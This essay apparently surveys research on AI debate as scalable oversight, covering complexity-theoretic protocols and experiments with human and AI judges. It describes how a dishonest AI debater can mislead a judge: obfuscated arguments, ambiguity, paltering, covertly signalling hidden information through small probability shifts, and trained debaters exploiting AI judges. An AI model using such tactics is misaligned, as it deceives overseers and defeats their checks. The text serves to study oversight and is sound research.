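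2. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and there are two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure again, because 13 is the only prime there.
3. Alice says that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15 is prime. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
4. Alice says that 15 is the prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice could have put her mistake somewhere else, but her figures have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is always wrong. Doubling the range adds only one step, so with about a trillion numbers the debate would take 40 steps, and the judge would still test only one number.

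Bob's job is much harder than the judge's. At every step he has to know which half's count is wrong, so he needs to know how many primes each half really contains.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In the theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

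Without help, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If a system offers a solution, the judge can also settle problems in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, like a completed sudoku. Letting an opponent reply further extends the range of problems the judge can settle. Alice then wins only if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good answer. In a longer debate, she needs a first statement that lets her follow any reply from Bob with another statement to which he has no good answer, and so on.

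If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the best move in a game such as Go, if the rules limit the number of turns. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

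In this theorem, the side with the right answer always wins. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that we can choose a judge to suit each problem. Human judges may not be suitable. Irving and colleagues say that their complexity arguments are only analogies, and that experiments will have to show whether people judge well enough.

### Errors that nobody can find

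*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of the proposal with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop some of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers' solution was to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

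They had no solution for obfuscated arguments. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges, chosen so that the smaller factor is about equally likely to be in any of them, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters have run the test, so they know that exactly one of her 100 statements is false, but neither knows which.

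If Bob challenges a statement at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the false one. If the range he picks is still too large for the judge to check, Alice can divide it into 100 smaller ranges, and his chance of finding the error falls to one in 10,000.

Bob can tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a liar can say the same about an honest argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge thinks it is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If he checks one step at random and finds it correct, his confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to about 50.3%.

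Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob might persuade the judge that the test is much easier to verify than Alice's claims about factors. But they thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones. To construct one, a liar starts with a relevant claim that would probably be true if his answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions he has several false claims to build on, and he may not know which ones are false.

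Obfuscated arguments are a counterexample to Aristotle's view that when the truth loses, its advocates are at fault. Alice's argument must contain a flaw because its conclusion is false. Bob is as able as she is and knows the right answer, but he still loses because he can't find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could have proved by writing out a complete argument for someone to check. They think this is a serious restriction. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

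### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept this restriction in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and build a protocol, or set of rules, for debate around it. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob reads it and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find the mistake because each step is simple enough to check without further debate. Alice's argument about the 100 ranges would fail because she would have to show that no number in them is a factor, which would take more steps than any computer could write.

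The honest debater always has a winning strategy that takes little more work than writing out the argument, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the argument is.

People often disagree, so another version of the protocol has Alice predict what they would say. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because it has a clear flaw, and predicts that three-quarters of raters would agree. If Bob challenges the prediction, the judge asks the raters, and Alice wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

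In this version, the number of judgements still doesn't depend on the argument's length, provided that small errors in the predictions can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. But the number can be very large. By the paper's formula, settling one challenge would take about 20 million judgements, even if an error in the individual judgements never shifted the final answer by more than its own size. People writing proofs like this rarely look for the smallest possible numbers, so the figure doesn't predict how many judgements would be needed in practice.

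Brown-Cohen and colleagues also turn the central claim of Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper, which was presented as something that might or might not be true, into a requirement for the rules. They define a successful protocol as one whose rules make honesty less work than lying.

### Estimating instead of pointing

Writing everything out loses one of the main attractions of debate: debaters could examine a small part of an argument too large to write down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible again by changing Bob's task. Alice again divides her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to say which part is wrong. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she scores points, and she scores more the further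 off his estimate was.

Suppose Alice uses the argument about the 100 ranges. Bob says that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor, but that one of them certainly contains a factor. Alice picks a range and says that 99% is too low. If the range contains no factor, which happens in 99 cases out of 100, she gains 0.01 points. Otherwise she loses 0.99 points, so on average she gains nothing. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

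In the original game, Alice usually won when neither debater could find the error. She doesn't under these rules, because the burden of proof is now on the person making the claim.

The disadvantage is that some honest arguments also fail. If Alice gives 100 true statements, all essential to her conclusion, Bob can make the same estimates and say that one of the statements must be false. She can correctly reply that 99% is too low for any of them, but she gains only 0.01 points. The protocol guarantees an honest Alice a good score only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't create a large doubt about the conclusion. If each of 100 essential statements has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 100%. But if Alice says that two-thirds of the published studies support a claim, and she needs only a majority, the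 same 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

An honest Alice who can find a stable argument, and who knows whether each part of it is true, does well against any opponent. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is weaker. For any strategy she uses, some Bob with somewhat more computing power than hers can keep her score low, but he may have to be designed specifically for her. He also succeeds only on average over many questions, so some of her wrong answers may still succeed. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so Alice generally has to divide her claim into only a few parts at a time.

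The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The July 2026 version corrects it.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses immediately. If it isn't, he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that part.

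Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a claim, and she lists 66 that she says do. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by checking one at random. If she had listed only 50 papers, one false statement would be enough to overturn the majority, and his chance might be as low as one in 50. If her argument instead depended on 100 statements all being true, his chance might be one in 100.

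Debate can leave the judge with far less to check. Suppose Alice divides her claim three times, into 99 parts each time, and Bob always has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false part. He then reaches a false statement that the judge can check in at least one debate out of 64, on average. If they repeat the debate 200 times, he has about a 96% chance of catching her at least once. An honest Alice would win all 200 debates. Without debate, the judge would have to check all of the roughly 970,000 final statements.

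Bob uses the same random challenge that failed against the obfuscated argument. It works here because the rules reject any argument it would fail against. Barnes and Christiano had suggested that judges might be able to trust arguments that hold unless they contain many errors, and Li and colleagues turn this into a precise rule.

Their guarantee is stronger than the one for estimating probabilities because it covers every question, not just the average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's statements are false. But Alice still has to find an argument that holds up despite some errors and know whether its parts are true, and the judge has to be right about the final statement.

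Li and colleagues also show that no other protocol of this kind could do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for judgements. So better rules alone can't make debate work for fragile arguments that are too long to write out.

### Will training find the honest strategy?

These theorems show that an honest strategy can win, but not that training will produce one. Irving and colleagues had already worried that two systems might become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encountered any, and then be defeated by a system that had started lying again.

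Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from the verdicts. They construct problems on which competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This poses a difficulty for AI debate, which relies on competition to expose lies.

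Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can cause a learner to make many more mistakes. They describe problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, every learner makes mistakes in proportion to *d* × *k*. Errors in the feedback don't multiply like this in ordinary online learning, where a learner normally sees the right answer after each attempt. These are worst cases built for a proof, and the effect may be smaller in real problems, but judges like Aristotle's jurors who surrender to the litigants would be a serious problem in training as well as in court.

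### Accurate arguments with a second purpose

A debate that ends with the right verdict can still affect the judge in other ways. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue point out that a debater can usually win in many ways, and so has some freedom to choose what else the judge learns.

Suppose two AI systems are debating whether a bridge design is safe. It is safe, and one of the systems, Alice, could show this with any of several accurate arguments. She chooses one that emphasizes a steel company's good record and leaves out its recent failures, which have nothing to do with this bridge. The judge correctly decides that the design is safe, but also forms too high an opinion of the company. This is the paltering that AI persuaders used to support conspiracy theories, except that here the main conclusion is true.

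Barnes and Christiano's rule against misleading implications lets a debater dispute whether the opponent's accurate claims support the opponent's answer. The rule wouldn't help Bob here, because Alice's claims do support her answer.

Holland and colleagues prove something narrower than this example suggests. They analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities, and suppose that she wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact. She can shift each report slightly up or down without losing, because the judge has to tolerate small errors. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof shows that she can send the judge extra information and still win, but not that the judge will notice the information or believe anything false. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent errors across several rounds.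 This would limit the method but give the judge more work, and it wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which accurate arguments to use.

### Does the advantage come from nature or from the rules?

Changing the rules can change who wins, even when the facts and the debaters' abilities stay the same. The table compares a false claim that has one hidden error with a true claim whose supporting statements are all essential. In both cases, each statement is too complicated for the judge to check without dividing it further.

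| Rules | False claim, with one of 100 statements wrong | True claim, with 100 essential statements |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Alice usually wins | Alice wins |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Alice loses | Alice wins if she can write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice gains nothing on average | Alice gains almost nothing |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Alice loses for using a fragile argument | Alice loses for using a fragile argument |

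Most of truth's advantage in AI debate therefore comes from the rules of the debate. Aristotle might not have objected to this, since he admired cities whose laws kept speakers to the point.

The rules still depend on two facts that are independent of them. The first is that a false conclusion can't follow from parts that are all true, so a liar's argument must contain at least one false part. The second is that people can usually judge small claims correctly. A judge who has no idea how many primes there are below a trillion can still see that 15 isn't prime. If judges usually got the final small claim wrong, dividing an argument into parts would help the liar. This second fact is a modest form of the natural instinct for truth that Aristotle described.

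The rules also favour some truths over others. The newer protocols reward true claims supported by an argument that is either written out in full or still holds after a few errors. An expert who is right because of long experience may lose under all of them if she can't divide what she knows into parts that a judge could check.

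## Does the true side win in AI debate experiments?

The theorems about AI debate assume that judges are usually right about small, clear claims. To test real judges, researchers take questions with known answers, give two debaters some advantage over the judge, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Unlike in the chatbot experiments, both sides have an advocate, and the advocates are often copies of the same model, so these experiments come closest to testing the equal-skill version of Aristotle's claim.

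### A story the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the judge never sees. One defends the right answer to a question about the story, and the other a tempting wrong answer. Each turn, a debater can write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge's screen highlights real quotations from the story. The judge can ask questions and end the debate at any time, but loses a few points for each extra round.

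The judge is much like an Athenian juror listening to two litigants, and because the stories are fictional, he can't rely on general knowledge. At the start of 91% of the debates, the judge gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this setup to represent a worst case of training AI systems on human ratings.

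Consultancy is a weak baseline because consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed them would be right only half the time. With an ordinary adviser who was right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore qualifies its summary of these experiments: judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate *when* the consultant is wrong half the time. The comparison measures how much an opponent helps against an unreliable adviser, not whether debate is better than asking a mostly honest system.

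### The early experiments

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates on questions from the same collection, and neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues used longer debates and recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter.

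In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. That fits Aristotle's view that when the truth loses, its advocates are to blame. But in 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or just after changing his mind, so the honest debater had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants who hid the relevant evidence.

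Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters on the same kind of story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their best debaters used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
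| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters help or harm the judge. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which had not read the story, chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. They then ran a tournament and rated each debater on its wins and losses, as in chess. Debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones, so judges became more accurate as debaters improved. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because optimisation helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

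The truth advantage was fixed in the earlier log-odds model, but in these experiments it grew or shrank as the speakers improved, depending on whether they had an opponent. This effect of having an opponent is probably the best evidence that debate itself favours the truth, at least for debaters at the level of GPT-4 Turbo arguing about a text they can quote.

### When the judge can see everything

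The certified quotations may explain much of this success. A debater who has the right answer can often find a sentence in the story that supports it, and the opponent can't invent one. The judge may then be right because the debater showed him the evidence, whether or not he is good at weighing arguments.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate did well on reading comprehension tasks that hid the text from the judge. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer without a debate.

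Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes debate helpful when no information is hidden from the judge. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither model has to defend a position it disagrees with. In the comparison condition, the first model defends its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than one in which a consultant must argue for a wrong answer.

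They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no detectable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might supply an input for which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge can work through it. In the two pairs with no improvement, the judge tended to treat the critic's objection as one more opinion.

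Leaving out the later rounds made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the effect came from a single critique. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But their result agrees with the puzzle experiments on people, in which being able to check an argument mattered more than having somebody to argue with.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges of a story about an imaginary planet have no prior opinions about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, because many people already had strong views on the subject. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. They assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o acted as both debater and consultant, and could cite reference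 sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not statistically significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

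Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points, compared with 4.7 among sceptics) because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. This difference between the groups is uncertain, since a test of whether the effect of debate depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13).

Judges who started with the wrong answer changed it after a debate more often than judges who started with the right one, whatever their confidence. Among those who started with low confidence, 62% of the judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, and 12% of those who were right switched away from it. Among the most confident judges, the figures were 33% and 13%. The judges who started out right may have known more about the subject, which would also have made them harder to mislead.

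*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported on debates about subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and given up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

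Each participant judged a single session. Of the 92 who read a debate on the claim they were asked about, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. Only four of the 38 who started out right changed their minds, compared with 19 of the 54 who started out wrong. After consultancy, 18 of 41 people abandoned a right answer and 16 of 39 abandoned a wrong one, so consultants changed more minds than debaters did, but about equally in both directions. Consultancy also raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100, although people were no more accurate than before.

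The evidence is stronger for the improvement than for the final score. Random guessing could easily produce 53 right answers out of 92, and chance could also explain the final gap of about 9 points between debate and consultancy. The rules may also have made the false side's job harder. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with a broader claim. In the Concorde debate, the false side's broader claim was that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. Without that restriction, a debater could have conceded Concorde and looked for a subtler way to mislead.

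### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The results were mixed, though the paper's title says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read both sides. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and three other large commercial models showed little change or none that was clear. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

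The larger models had little room to improve because the facts were probably in their training data. To create room, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to respond authentically from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may only have been staying in character.

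Rahman and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they gave AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debate, these judges were correct in up to 78.5% of cases, compared with about 70% for both people and ordinary AI judges.

Carro and colleagues also sorted human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. In a separate experiment, letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion could favour error. In panels of three, a lone judge with the correct background belief gave up its answer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge with the false one. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the lone judge with the false belief gave up its answer more often. Judges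 who share a model probably make the same mistakes, whereas Condorcet's theorem about majorities assumes that judges err independently.

### Being right and being persuaded

GPT-5.2 was right after 90% of the debates and the human judges after 58%, but that doesn't mean the truth was more persuasive to GPT-5.2, which could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debates. A judge who ignored the debate would be right as often afterward as before, and someone who looked only at the final score might credit the honest debater for the correct answers.

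Accuracy can also fall when the truth is more persuasive, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions. Consultants arguing for the truth changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the judge had started out wrong, compared with 51% for consultants arguing for a falsehood when the judge had started out right. The same model argued for both, so the truth had a clear advantage. But judges had started out right more often than wrong, which gave the consultants arguing for falsehoods more chances to mislead. They talked judges out of 71 right answers, while the truthful consultants corrected only 62 wrong ones. In the remaining sessions, where consultant and judge had agreed from the start, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

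Measuring how far debate moved judges on the log-odds scale roughly accounts for what they already knew. For comparison, the earlier illustration assumed an advantage of 0.4.

| Task and judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Shift towards the truth (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters, human judges | About 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| Hidden story, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 88% | 1.6 |
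| Hidden story, AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 76% | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar science, human judges | 41% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Unfamiliar science, GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 0.5 |
| COVID-19 claims, human judges | 63% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar science, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | −0.4 |
| Unfamiliar science, Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | −1.1 |

The calculation treats each group of judges as a single person, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. The truth has a large advantage when the judge knows nothing and the debaters can quote a text the judge can't see. It has a smaller advantage when people judge real-world claims. With some AI judges, it has no advantage or even a disadvantage.

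### Sincerity and truth

As in the chatbot experiments, a debater defending the truth is usually also defending its own opinion, so the honest side might win because its advocate is sincere. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separated sincerity from truth by using questions with no agreed right answer, such as moral dilemmas between breaking a promise and breaking the law. They asked four models about 300 questions, repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

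All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without being told which side that model favoured, it tended to prefer the arguments against the model's own position, and rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and may produce more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that the debaters and the judge had similar opinions. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of its decisions on a question, regardless of which debater defended it. If the judge already agreed with most of the debaters' opinions, they would win more often when they argued for those opinions, even with weaker arguments. So the study doesn't establish that sincerity persuades, but it shows that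 a debater can have an advantage on questions where neither side is known to be true. In an experiment that uses only questions with known answers, such an advantage could look like an effect of truth.

The study also found that when the debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured whoever spoke second. Many experiments avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time.

### Settling the disagreement together

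In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of strong models independently answer expert-level multiple-choice questions. They kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two was right, so each side began with its own answer. In the debate condition, both models had to keep defending their first answers before a much weaker AI judge. In the collaborative condition, they looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

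| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

With debate, the judge's accuracy was about the same as chance. On the hardest questions, which came from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy after debate was between 33% and 44%, depending on the models, so the wrong side tended to win. The same judges got 51% to 58% of those questions right when they read separate arguments, which suggests that the exchange itself made the right answer harder to identify. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments against the equal-skill version of Aristotle's claim, though the two debaters were different models and one was usually better than the other.

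Collaboration seems to have helped by taking the decision away from the judge. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. So the 62.1% mostly measures how often the model that was right convinced the one that was wrong. Always believing the more accurate model in each pair would have produced 64.6% without any discussion.

Sometimes the model with the right answer switched to the wrong one. GPT-4o was especially prone to changing its answer, with 50% of its recorded changes going from wrong to right and 36% from right to wrong. When both models settle on a wrong answer, the judge loses its only warning, their disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, as the members of the puzzle groups were, but a liar could refuse to be convinced.

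### How much abler than the judge?

Jiang and colleagues' judges were small models, and a stronger judge, GPT-4, did slightly better with debate than with collaboration. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, similarly found that judges did better in debates about common misconceptions as their general ability increased. Debaters gained nothing from being more able, which makes sense if the two debaters' abilities offset each other. On one of the other sets of questions, greater ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

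A judge can also be too similar to the debaters to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker. Carro and colleagues (2026) tentatively suggest that some AI judges got worse for similar reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models too weak to evaluate its arguments. But by the same reasoning the human judges should have done badly, since they knew far less than the debaters, and they improved. Elasky and colleagues' condition seems more useful because it is about the judge's ability at the specific task. A judge can gain from listening if it is worse than the critic at spotting errors but can check an error once someone points it out.

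Nearly all of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself, and judges became more accurate at answering questions about stories hidden from them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring than models trained only on the judge's ratings. Also in 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.
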